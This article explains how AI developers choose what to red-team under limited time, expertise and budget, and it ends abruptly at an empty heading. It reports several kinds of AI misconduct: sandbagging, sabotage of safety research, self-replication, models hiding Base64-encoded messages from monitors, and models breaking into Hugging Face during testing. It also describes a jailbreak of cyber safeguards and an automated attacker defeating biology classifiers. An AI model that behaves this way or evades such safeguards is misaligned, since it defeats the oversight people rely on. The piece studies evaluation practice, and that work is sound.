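# How AI safety teams decide which model behaviours to red-team when time and money are limited

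## What is red-teaming, and what has to be rationed?

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI model fail or do harm, to find its weaknesses before others do. A tester might pose as a poisoner looking for a recipe, or hide an instruction in a web page that the model will read. AI companies do this before they release a model and often afterwards, using their own staff, outside specialists and, increasingly, other AI models as attackers.

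The term "red-teaming" comes from the military. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game adopted by the Prussian army in 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy. The RAND Corporation later used red for the Soviet Union in its Cold War simulations, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency set up red teams to probe the security of classified systems. In computer security, the term still has a fairly strict meaning. A red team simulates an adversary's attacks so that defenders can learn from them (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, 2025). AI developers use the term more loosely. In the interviews behind *Organization Matters* (2025), some practitioners used it to mean simulated attacks, while others meant checking in advance that a system would not produce harmful content.

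According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), red-teamers aim for a complete view of a system's "harm surface", meaning all the ways it might do damage. No team gets near that for a general-purpose model, because people can ask it about anything, in many languages, over conversations of any length, and it may have tools that let it act. Most of the surface goes untested, and someone has to choose what to test. Red teams often miss bugs, especially when they have limited access or resources, so finding no risks does not mean that the risks are low, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

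### One danger, four kinds of test

People often use "red-teaming" to mean safety testing in general, which confuses it with three related practices. A model helping someone make a biological weapon is a good running example, because Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published results from red-teaming and from each of the other three.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do at its best. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 with a system card, the document a company publishes alongside a model to report its tests and results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) includes two long virology tasks, in which the model must plan every step of acquiring a pathogen. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on these tasks, both above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as the level worth noting. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while human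 experts averaged 0.221.

Numbers like these depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools or further training. An ordinary Claude model would refuse many such questions, and a refusal scores the same as not knowing the answer. Anthropic therefore ran several of the biology tests on a "helpful-only" version, one without safeguards.

To red-team the same danger, specialists built catastrophic scenarios with the model's help, then rated each scenario for feasibility (0 to 3) and uplift (0 to 4). Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than without it. The biology experts gave a median uplift of 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but another gave it 0. The sessions also revealed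 problems that a fixed exam would probably miss. The model made scaling errors of an order of magnitude, gave doses that proved to be guesses, and dismissed practical obstacles until somebody challenged it. Testers caught the errors if they knew enough to challenge the model, and otherwise carried them forward.

Those uplift ratings are expert opinion. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues more broadly that red-teaming exercises usually stop once harmful content appears and rarely compare it with what a motivated person could do using ordinary web search. Uplift trials make this comparison. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes one from March 2026, in which Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities gave some novices several leading models and others only internet search, then set both groups the same kind of biosecurity tasks.

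A behaviour evaluation tests what a model tends to do. A model may know how to plan a weapon and still decline to help with one. Anthropic has an AI investigator run about 4,100 simulated sessions with each model, using a list of about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. A separate judge model scores the transcripts on several dozen dimensions, including whether the model gave meaningful help towards a biological weapon. The scores are mainly useful for comparing models, since their absolute size depends on which scenarios are on the list. Mythos 5.1 went along with misuse in general slightly more than Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, and it more readily accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't check, which in biology could include a user's claim to work in a licensed laboratory.

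A safeguard test checks whether refusals, filters and monitoring stop people from using a model's dangerous abilities. Anthropic relies partly on classifiers to guard against biological weapons. These are programs that scan conversations in real time and block dangerous ones. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic tested these classifiers with bug bounties, which invite people to break a defence for a reward. It then ran an automated attacker on the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers. Anthropic reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that the automated attacker matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 pairings of question and classifier generation.

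The bug bounty was also red-teaming. "Red-teaming" describes how testers work, by attacking, while the other three terms describe what a test measures, so a test can fit more than one category. Experts who build weapons scenarios are red-teaming a model's ability, and bounty hunters are red-teaming its safeguards. A pre-written virology exam is a capability evaluation but not red-teaming.

It is still useful to keep the measurements separate, because they can give opposite results for one model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos still share the same underlying model in the newest release. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. An alarming virology score for the underlying model therefore applies to both, but a reassuring test of Fable's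 classifiers is no evidence that Mythos is safe. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry body, recommends testing both the bare model and the system built around it.

### Threat models and the paperwork

A threat category is a broad kind of harm that testers treat as a unit, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over AI systems. A threat model is a more specific account of who or what causes the harm, by which steps, and what the AI contributes. Anthropic uses two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. In the first, someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, makes a known weapon with the AI's help. In the second, a well-resourced team develops a new weapon and uses the AI in place of one of the world's few leading specialists.

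What to test depends on the threat model. The virology tasks are relevant to the threat from an amateur with a known weapon. To assess the threat from a well-resourced team, Anthropic compared the model with 57 skilled human participants at modelling and designing RNA sequences. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 may well be able to help the amateur, and treats the model as if it can. It also concluded that the model cannot yet replace a specialist.

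A safety framework is a company's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does about the results. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have each published one. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) finds that all five tie deployment to risk thresholds but differ substantially in how they define and test those thresholds. A risk report is a periodic assessment of the risk from all of a company's models, taking their safeguards into account. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, and the August 2026 report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

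### Three decisions that are easy to confuse

A company that says it "prioritised" biological risk could mean any of three things.

A developer's safety framework largely determines which threat categories, such as biology, are on the list for testing. A category missing from the list may get no hours, however good the testers are. Open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for problems without a set topic, can reveal a missing category. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a mark of only 10% for its use of outsiders in open-ended red-teaming. The developer had praised its network of expert red-teamers but had not committed to a process for finding new kinds of risk.

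It could also mean that a particular model got deep testing. Teams have to decide how deeply to test each new release. Anthropic may skip laborious work such as uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, reasoning that the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. This is sensible if the company can tell beforehand which models push the frontier.

Or it could mean that testers tested certain attacks or behaviours within the category first. Anthropic's biology testing concentrates more on long projects with many steps than on what a single answer might reveal. The simulated sessions in its behaviour evaluation are mostly in English, which Anthropic says gives too little weight to bad behaviour that appears more readily in other languages.

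Confusing a test with the category it belongs to leads to misreadings of the documents. For example, Anthropic plans to retire a test of whether models can design DNA fragments that evade the screening done by gene-synthesis companies, because it doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work in a laboratory. It is keeping the biology category, but a reader skimming for cuts might conclude that the company is going easier on biology.

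### How OpenAI scopes a campaign

Little published research covers how red teams choose what to test. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming, none of which reported a pre-engagement stage, the planning that comes before an attack. They want teams to use that stage to estimate what each part of a system is worth and how likely attackers are to exploit it. Companies may well do such planning without writing it up.

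OpenAI has written some of this up in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), which describes how the company runs a campaign, its term for an effort with a defined scope to test one model, system or issue. The models discussed are old now, but the design questions have not changed much.

A campaign starts with threat modelling. OpenAI's own staff usually make the first choice of areas to test, since they see early results and know what the model's training was meant to improve. They consider where they expect new abilities, where earlier models broke content policies, how people will use the product, and the context of its release. Ideally, each area then gets a starting hypothesis that answers the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" This process favoured natural sciences, cybersecurity, and autonomous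 or power-seeking behaviour for GPT-4, a text model, and misleading pictures, bias and representation for the image generator DALL-E 3.

The areas chosen for testing determine who does it. A chemistry question needs chemists, while a question about political imagery may need people from several countries who speak the relevant languages. Outside testers may also broaden the staff's list of areas, based on their expertise or early findings.

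Next comes the version of the model that testers receive. Ahmad and colleagues set out four options, and none of them does everything.

| Version | What it can show | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | Emerging abilities and baseline risk | Harder to use, may understate later abilities, takes extra technical work to provide |
| Early model with some safeguards | Whether refusals hold | Differs from the product that users will get |
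| Pre-release model with safeguards in the model and the system | Whether some of the surrounding filters hold | May lack the live product's enforcement and monitoring |
| Released product | All the defences working together | Users already have it |

Findings from tests run too early may be obsolete by launch, but if testers wait for the finished product, the public is exposed to it before they report.

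Testers' instructions and interfaces also affect what they test. Exploratory testers get open-ended instructions, while organisers of structured campaigns choose the areas and threat models beforehand. API access suits testers who want to send prompts in bulk, but an ordinary chat window is closer to what users will see.

At the end, each tester hands in a record that usually contains the prompts and the model's replies, the kind of harm, a risk level such as low, medium or high, and the reasons for that level. OpenAI staff check the examples against company policy and turn some into automated tests that they can run cheaply on later models. When red-teamers found that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text in variants of Base64, a standard way of encoding data, OpenAI built further evaluations of whether one model could pass concealed text to another. A problem found in one afternoon can therefore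 take up part of the testing budget for years.

Ahmad and colleagues give no rule for weighing the inputs against each other. If staff expect a new model to be much more capable in chemistry, while old policy problems keep turning up in self-harm, the paper has no method for deciding which area gets the next expert.

### What runs short, and three ways to share it out

Calendar time runs short first, because testers need a version worth testing and the release date usually comes soon after. Expert hours are also scarce, and Ahmad and colleagues expect the demands on experts to grow, because as a model gets better at virology, a person needs to know more virology to judge its answers. Automated attackers and simulated sessions use up computing power. Access to the model is a particular problem for outside evaluators (the government institutes, non-profits and firms that test models they did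 not build), because only the developer of a closed model can supply a version without safeguards.

Teams can trade some of these resources for others. Anthropic's automated attacker used more computing but saved people's time, taking one or two days where the bug bounties took weeks to months. Even with more computing, teams still have to choose what to test. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far a test result can shift belief under a fixed budget, and finds that below a certain rate of harm, no benchmark of feasible size can provide the required evidence of safety.

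If a model gives a catastrophic answer once in 10,000 attempts on average, a team that makes 1,000 independent attempts will miss the failure about 90% of the time. The team would need roughly 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Kaur checked eight evaluation suites and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Testers have three main ways to choose which behaviours to test. They can rank behaviours by expected harm (the severity of each possible outcome times its likelihood, summed over the outcomes) and start with the largest. They can test for the worst case, starting with the most damaging outcome they cannot rule out, however unlikely, and assuming a capable and determined attacker. Or they can set a capability threshold in advance, then test more deeply or add stronger safeguards once a model reaches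 it.

Companies mix these approaches. Anthropic sets capability thresholds for biological weapons, but it also runs many of its biology tests with the safeguards off, which comes close to assuming a worst-case attacker. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) partly on a claim that the "expected harm" from known misalignment is low.

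## How much time, expertise and computing do testers have?

How far a team gets with any of these approaches depends on its time, expertise and computing. Of these, calendar time before a release is the best documented publicly, and testers say they are getting less of it.

### From months to days

OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4, which came out in 2023. By April 2025, it was giving them only days with its new model o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The best-known account of this change is the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), which drew on eight people familiar with the testing, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

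Windows Central reported, citing one source, that GPT-4's testers discovered dangerous capabilities two months into their work. A testing period of a few days would have ended long before then. But GPT-4's testers were probably working out what to look for as they went. Later teams inherited their questions and automated tests, so some of what took two months then might take an afternoon now. A short testing period still leaves less time to find dangers that nobody has written a test for.

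Testers also complained that testing was too shallow. OpenAI had committed to working with outside experts to train its models further on custom data, then test whether they could assist with something like a biological weapon. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this demanding testing only on older, less capable models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini gave one such result for GPT-4o and none for any newer model.

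Testers described similar constraints in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026). Some said they got days with a model, down from weeks. Researchers also often have to share a single, rate-limited access point with other testers.

A cap on requests can limit testing more than the number of days available. Suppose five teams equally share an access point that accepts 1,000 requests an hour, around the clock, so each team can send 4,800 a day. A team needs roughly 30,000 attempts to be fairly sure of catching a one-in-10,000 failure. Those attempts take just over six days if each is a single question, but 625 days if each is a 100-request agent task, in which the model works through many steps using tools.

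Outside testers can't insist on more, because developers give them access voluntarily. Governments can also limit that access. The Trump administration reportedly asked American developers not to share new models before release with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, then dropped the request in October 2026 (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

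### Hours, people and requests

Anthropic's 2026 system cards include some figures on how much testing particular groups did. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the November figures in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. METR, which appears twice in the table, is a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do.

| Model | Testers | Task | Published amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (June) | Five teams of three, each with a PhD biologist | Plan a biological catastrophe | 15 people |
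| Mythos 5 (June) | Ten PhD chemists | Design a new chemical agent | 7 with the model, 3 with only the internet |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Six PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI | Protect crops from an engineered fungus | 16 hours |
| Mythos 5 (June) | METR | Assess whether the model could automate AI research | 38 software tasks and a research task |
| Fable 5 (June) | AISI | Break the cybersecurity safeguards | A few hours, then about 2 more days |
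| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Five PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI | Protect crops from an engineered fungus | 16 hours |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | METR | Assess whether the model could automate AI research | 10 business days of access |
| Fable 5.1 (September) | Trajectory Labs | Break the cybersecurity safeguards | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests |
| Fable 5.1 (September) | 10a Labs | Break the cybersecurity safeguards | Over 6,700 prompts |
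| Mythos 5.2 (November) | 16 participants in each of two exercises | Problems involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare earths | 16 hours |

AISI's work on Fable 5 shows what a couple of extra days of testing can add. Its red-teamers took only a few hours to find a jailbreak (a way round the safeguards) that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they had extended it to agent tasks, where it sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps. They could not yet get the model to complete long tasks reliably, and they were still testing when Anthropic published these findings. Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top red-teamers, which a one-day test could not have checked.

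Having little time also affected both of METR's assessments. In June, METR used what it called a "minimal set of tasks" and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It said a more confident assessment would take more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer. In September, with 10 business days of access, METR relied mainly on background information and on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It used its own tests as a supplement. This is a reasonable way to use two weeks, but it makes the outside check depend more on the company being checked.

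Quartz (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic, the US government, AISI and other outside groups had spent thousands of hours red-teaming Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before launch. However, total hours of work don't show how many days of access testers had. Twenty-five people working eight-hour days would put in 2,000 hours in 10 business days. They could try many more attacks than one person, but would still have only those 10 days to follow up on what they found. AISI built its jailbreak for agent tasks on the one for single questions, so extra staff on the first day might not have produced it any sooner.

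Request counts are also an imperfect measure of how thorough testing was. Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs sent about 13,200 messages between them. Even if each message were an independent attempt, they would have about a 27% chance of missing a failure that happens once in 10,000 attempts. Trajectory Labs' testers were trying to reproduce working attacks on known software flaws, which takes many requests per attempt, so the number of full attempts was much lower. But skilled attackers don't choose their messages at random, so a raw count can understate their chance of finding a failure.

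### What a test costs

Developers publish much less about money. The clearest figure comes from Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp. The company was asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Canal told Axios that doing this responsibly would mean buying details of such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices. One frontier AI company dismissed this and told him that its model could just find new flaws on the open internet.

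ExploitBench, which Anthropic uses, contains 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. At those prices, a benchmark of 41 unpublished flaws would cost about $2 million to $4 million, and it would lose much of its value as software makers found and fixed them.

Running a test is cheaper, though long agent tasks can still be expensive. Anthropic ran ExploitBench on Mythos 5 in 410 attempts of up to 300 turns each. It charges customers of its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, $8 per million tokens (fragments of text) that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. At those prices, if every attempt used all 300 turns and the model read 50,000 tokens and wrote 500 on each turn, one attempt would cost $126 and all 410 would cost about $52,000 before any discounts. A developer testing its own model pays only for running the machines, so the same test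 costs outsiders more unless the developer gives them free access.

Expert time could cost a similar amount. In the June crop exercise, six teams of two worked for 16 hours, or 192 person-hours. At an assumed $150 an hour, the participants' time would cost about $29,000, and independent experts then had to grade the results.

### What money cannot speed up

The two tests cost similar amounts, but the computing test is much easier to repeat. ExploitGym, another set of hacking tasks, contains 869 software flaws, and Anthropic gave its models up to six hours on each. That is up to 5,214 hours of running time in total, but somebody with enough machines could run all the tasks at once, finish in six hours and repeat the test the next day.

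The crop exercise was a safe stand-in for weapons work. Anthropic wanted to know whether biologists without the relevant speciality could match specialists if both had the model, so it needed specialists to take part. The June participants included a world-leading expert on the fungus and another on crop resistance to the disease it causes. Few people have that expertise. Participants also can't come fresh to a problem they have already worked on, so repeating the exercise on the next model requires new participants or a new problem.

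A proper control group would take even longer. Graders estimated that the June teams would have needed 40 to 95 working days (8 to 19 weeks) to produce their plans without AI tools. To measure the difference directly, Anthropic would have to pay people to work unaided for that long, and the model might be out of date by the time they finished. Graders' estimates are much quicker to get, but they don't measure the difference directly.

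Trials are also small because experts are scarce. In the June chemistry trial, seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet, which gives 21 possible pairings of a chemist with the model and one without it. If the chemist without the model did better in just three of those pairings, chance alone would produce a result at least that favourable to the model about 6% of the time, above the 5% cut-off that researchers commonly use. Anthropic reported significant uplift over the internet-only group. A trial this small can detect a large effect but could easily miss a moderate one.

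Anthropic doubts the scores on its DNA-screening test partly because the automated grader may pass designs that would not produce a working virus and reject valid ones. Checking this would require building the designs and testing them in a laboratory, which can take weeks however many people are available. It would also mean making a dangerous virus, which gives testers a second reason to stop at paper designs.

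Some behaviour takes a long time to appear. If a model starts cutting corners only in the third week of a project, testers may need about three weeks to see it. The LessWrong forum post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) mentions long tasks, memory and swarms of cooperating agents as sources of problems that are hard to trigger in short tests.

Developers can save time by reusing human test results. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, has been collecting the human results for Anthropic's RNA comparison since 2018. Anthropic reuses them for each new model, so repeating the comparison mostly takes computing instead of another slow test of people.

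### Testing before and after the final window

Companies reply that the last few days before release matter less than they used to. According to The Decoder, Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to efficiency gains from automation. Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model during training, then bases its final judgement on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Its risk reports also cover models it uses only internally. If these practices work, tests in the final days mostly confirm what the company already expects.

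The evidence for automation is fairly good for some jobs, such as attacking biology classifiers, where Anthropic's automated attacker kept up with the best human submissions. The case for early testing depends on whether an early version behaves like the final one, and the public evidence on this is thinner. OpenAI said the versions it tested were nearly identical to the ones it released, but a former technical employee called this a bad practice. In June Anthropic ran its red-teaming and uplift trials for chemical and biological weapons on an earlier version of Mythos 5 without safeguards. It had not directly compared that version with the final model, though it expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar. That may well be right, and Anthropic could check at least part of it with computing alone, by giving both versions the biology tasks that the final model doesn't refuse.

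Developers can also postpone work if the delay would inconvenience users more than it would endanger anyone. Anthropic launched Fable 5 sooner by focusing on how much its classifiers caught and how well they resisted attack. Reducing the number of harmless requests they blocked could wait until after the launch.

OpenAI reported that, during limited, monitored use inside the company, a model built to work on its own for very long periods showed unwanted behaviour that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, so developers also need close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene, and the ability to pause or roll back a model. The case supports monitoring models after testing ends, but it also shows the limits of doing so, because OpenAI learned about the behaviour only once the model was in use. Rolling back a model also can't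 remove weapon instructions that someone has already copied.

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the outside evaluator Apollo Research, also wants earlier testing, but for a different reason. He argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests. The week before Axios published his remarks, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing. Outside evaluators can test earlier only if they get early versions of a model. AISI did receive early versions of Mythos 5, but Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house.

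annawang's proposal combines continuous testing with a guaranteed minimum. A developer would take snapshots throughout training and send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each one. It could then use that snapshot only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. Training could continue in the meantime. annawang decided against pausing it, partly because developers would then have a reason to submit fewer snapshots. Ten calendar days is slightly less than METR had with Mythos 5.1, and 90 is about half of what OpenAI gave GPT-4's testers.

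## Which kinds of harm get into the testing programme at all?

More testing time helps only with harms that somebody has decided to look for. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published the criteria they use to choose which categories of harm their safety frameworks cover. The criteria overlap considerably, but the two companies take nearly opposite approaches to harms that are hard to measure.

### OpenAI's five criteria

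OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy first published in December 2023, divides dangerous abilities into Tracked Categories and Research Categories. The Tracked Categories are biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means AI speeding up AI research. OpenAI measures these abilities for every release the framework covers, and prepares safeguards for models that cross a capability threshold. The Research Categories are abilities that might contribute to severe harm but don't yet qualify for tracking.

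An ability qualifies only if it creates a risk that meets all five criteria. OpenAI hasn't published its assessment of each category against each criterion, so the right-hand column below only illustrates how biological weapons might meet them.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Biological weapons as an example |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can trace a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | A novice follows a model's advice through each stage of making a known pathogen |
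| Measurable | OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for harm | Expert-written tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the release |
| Severe | At least one plausible threat model ends in severe harm | An outbreak could kill thousands of people |
| Net new | The outcome was out of reach with the tools of 2021, at that scale or cost, or for that kind of attacker | Novices could not get expert help with laboratory work on demand |
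| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it after the event | Nobody can recall a pathogen that is already spreading |

OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It set the threshold this high so that the worst risks would get enough attention. Plenty of serious harm falls below the threshold. For example, a chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager could contribute to a death. OpenAI works on problems like this, but not under this framework.

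The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable narrows the list further. Suppose AI put millions of people out of work over several years, at a cost of $300 billion. That would be severe by OpenAI's definition and arguably net new, but it would probably fail this criterion because it would happen slowly and governments could retrain or compensate people. Many other large harms that build up slowly would probably fail too.

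The 2021 baseline for "net new" helps keep categories on the list. If OpenAI compared its models with its rivals' current ones, a danger would stop counting as new as soon as one competitor released a similar model. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, but that doesn't remove the category.

Some harms within a category get more attention than others. OpenAI groups biological and chemical threats together but prioritises biological tests, because it thinks biological attacks could be more severe. It then uses the biological results as indicators for the whole category, so a model that was unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology could look safer than it was.

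There are five Research Categories:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long harmful plan without human direction
- sandbagging, or performing differently in tests than in real use, for example by deliberately doing badly
- autonomous replication and adaptation, where a model survives, copies itself and acquires resources
- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological weapons

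Some of these are on the research list because the threat models or tests are immature. Others may do no direct harm but could weaken defences against something that does. For example, a low virology score could be meaningless if the model is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, approves the threat models for the tracked categories. OpenAI says it takes advice from outside experts, industry bodies and the US government where appropriate, but the company still makes the decision.

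### The rewrite OpenAI has promised

These criteria date from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework that contains them because models were approaching or reaching the highest levels of danger it describes.

The immediate cause was a model called Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the framework's top level, in cybersecurity. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level, although it had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models did so.

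No new version seems to have followed. OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom page listed none between 7 October and 9 November, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still covers the same three tracked categories.

The rewrite may not change those categories much. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it wanted to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, and that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. It didn't announce new criteria for choosing categories.

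### How Anthropic chooses

Anthropic explains its choices in an appendix to its February 2026 risk report. Anthropic believes that concentrating on a few risks will produce better safeguards and analysis, some of which will carry over to other risks, than spreading itself thin across many. It considers:

- whether a threat combines large potential damage with a high likelihood of that damage
- whether AI clearly adds to the risk from other technologies and background conditions
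- whether the scenario still looks reasonable when compared with history
- other factors, such as whether work on this threat would help with others, and how hard it would be to see the threat coming

There are no numerical cut-offs. Anthropic sometimes makes rough estimates of expected harm and at other times reasons informally.

Comparing threats with history lowers the priority of kinds of attack that have been rare or have done relatively little damage, unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. The exception covers some major threats. Anthropic, for instance, treats sabotage by highly capable AI systems as one of its main threats, even though nobody has records of it happening in the past.

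Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets out four threat models. Two are the chemical and biological threats already described, from amateurs making known weapons and well-resourced teams developing new ones. The third is misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the fourth is automated research and development.

The misalignment threat model covers sabotage by AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily. An AI system might tamper with safety research or with the training of its successor. Such sabotage may not kill anyone directly, so Anthropic measures its harm by how much it raises the odds of a later catastrophe. In the February report, Anthropic gives the example of sabotage that makes such a catastrophe 50% more likely. That would raise a 2% chance to 3%, so Anthropic would treat the expected harm from sabotage as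 about half that from the catastrophes themselves. Anthropic also expects work on sabotage to give it early practice with problems it will meet elsewhere.

The automated research threat model covers AI that could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, on the grounds that AI systems are probably strongest there, the field is easier to assess than the others, and faster AI research could quickly bring on the other threats. Ease of measurement therefore affects which part of the threat Anthropic tests, even though it isn't one of the company's criteria for choosing threats.

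Anthropic and OpenAI differ most in how they treat dangers that are hard to measure. OpenAI won't track a danger that it can't measure, while Anthropic treats a lack of early warning signs as a reason to put more effort into prevention. Anthropic keeps the threat of novel weapons on its list even though it describes that threat as "inherently uncertain". In February it rated the risk low, "but with substantial uncertainty".

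Cyberattacks are not one of the four threat models in Anthropic's policy, but the company still runs large sets of hacking tasks on its models and has outside groups attack its cybersecurity safeguards. The policy's list therefore leaves out a sizeable part of the testing. Listing a category commits a company to keep testing for it, but the company can also test for harms it hasn't listed.

### The lists side by side

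In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind looks for the main routes by which a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimum abilities a model would need. It added harmful manipulation in that version, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion.

| Kind of harm | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Anthropic's four threat models | Google DeepMind's framework |
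|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Two threat models | Included |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research Category | Not included | Included |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Not included, but tested | Included |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Included | Included |
| Misaligned or uncontrolled AI | Spread over several Research Categories | Included | Included |
| Manipulation or persuasion | Removed in 2025 | Not included | Included |

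All three companies cover biological and chemical weapons as well as automated AI research. Their most revealing disagreement is over persuasion, because OpenAI used to cover it and has explained why it stopped.

### How persuasion came off OpenAI's list

The first version of OpenAI's framework had a persuasion category. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), a model would have reached that category's Critical level if it could produce content that would convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest.

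OpenAI gave two main reasons for removing the persuasion category. It argued that many of the challenges around persuasion need solutions at the level of a whole system or society. It also said that persuasion risks did not meet the framework's criteria, and pointed to the framework's definition of severe harm.

OpenAI didn't explain which criteria persuasion fails, but severity is probably one. If a campaign used thousands of fake accounts to influence an election, it would be hard to convert the distorted result into thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The campaign may also fail the last criterion, because opinions usually change gradually and other people have time to respond. It could meet the others. There is a plausible route to harm, and the campaign could count as net new because AI might make such campaigns much cheaper. OpenAI had already defined levels of persuasive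 ability, so it must have thought they could be graded somehow.

That is a fair case for dealing with ordinary influence operations elsewhere, but it's much less convincing for a model at the old Critical level. If a model could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests, it might persuade a laboratory worker to hand over a pathogen, or an engineer to switch off a safety system. The harm could then be severe, sudden and impossible to undo.

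Mowshowitz makes a similar distinction. He accepts that other teams and society should deal with moderate persuasion risks, but argues that no response from society could cope with the Critical level, even with advance warning. He adds that a preparedness framework is supposed to track risks long before they become problems. He also reports an assessment generated by OpenAI's own model, o3, which described the company's argument as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended bringing persuasion back as at least a Research Category. A chatbot's assessment of its developer's policy is weak evidence, but the recommendation is sensible because the research list was designed for dangers that might become severe and don't yet qualify for tracking.

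OpenAI may also be inconsistent about which harms it tracks. It tracks self-improvement because rapid, hard-to-follow progress in AI could have severe consequences that are difficult to predict, so much of the expected harm is indirect. Extreme persuasion could also do most of its damage indirectly, through the people it persuaded. OpenAI could argue that self-improvement is easier to measure or harder to reverse, but it hasn't published that comparison.

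OpenAI still addresses manipulation in other ways, according to its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, includes rules on political manipulation. The company also restricts the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigators look for misuse, including influence operations. It supports technical standards and state laws that help people check where media came from.

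At least some of this work continues. In October 2026 OpenAI published an updated Model Spec and a report on disrupting "false front" operations that used AI. But rules and investigations don't replace a capability evaluation. Investigators usually have nothing to find until somebody starts misusing a model. If a new model were much more persuasive than the last one, these arrangements wouldn't require OpenAI to find out before releasing it.

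### When nobody has a test

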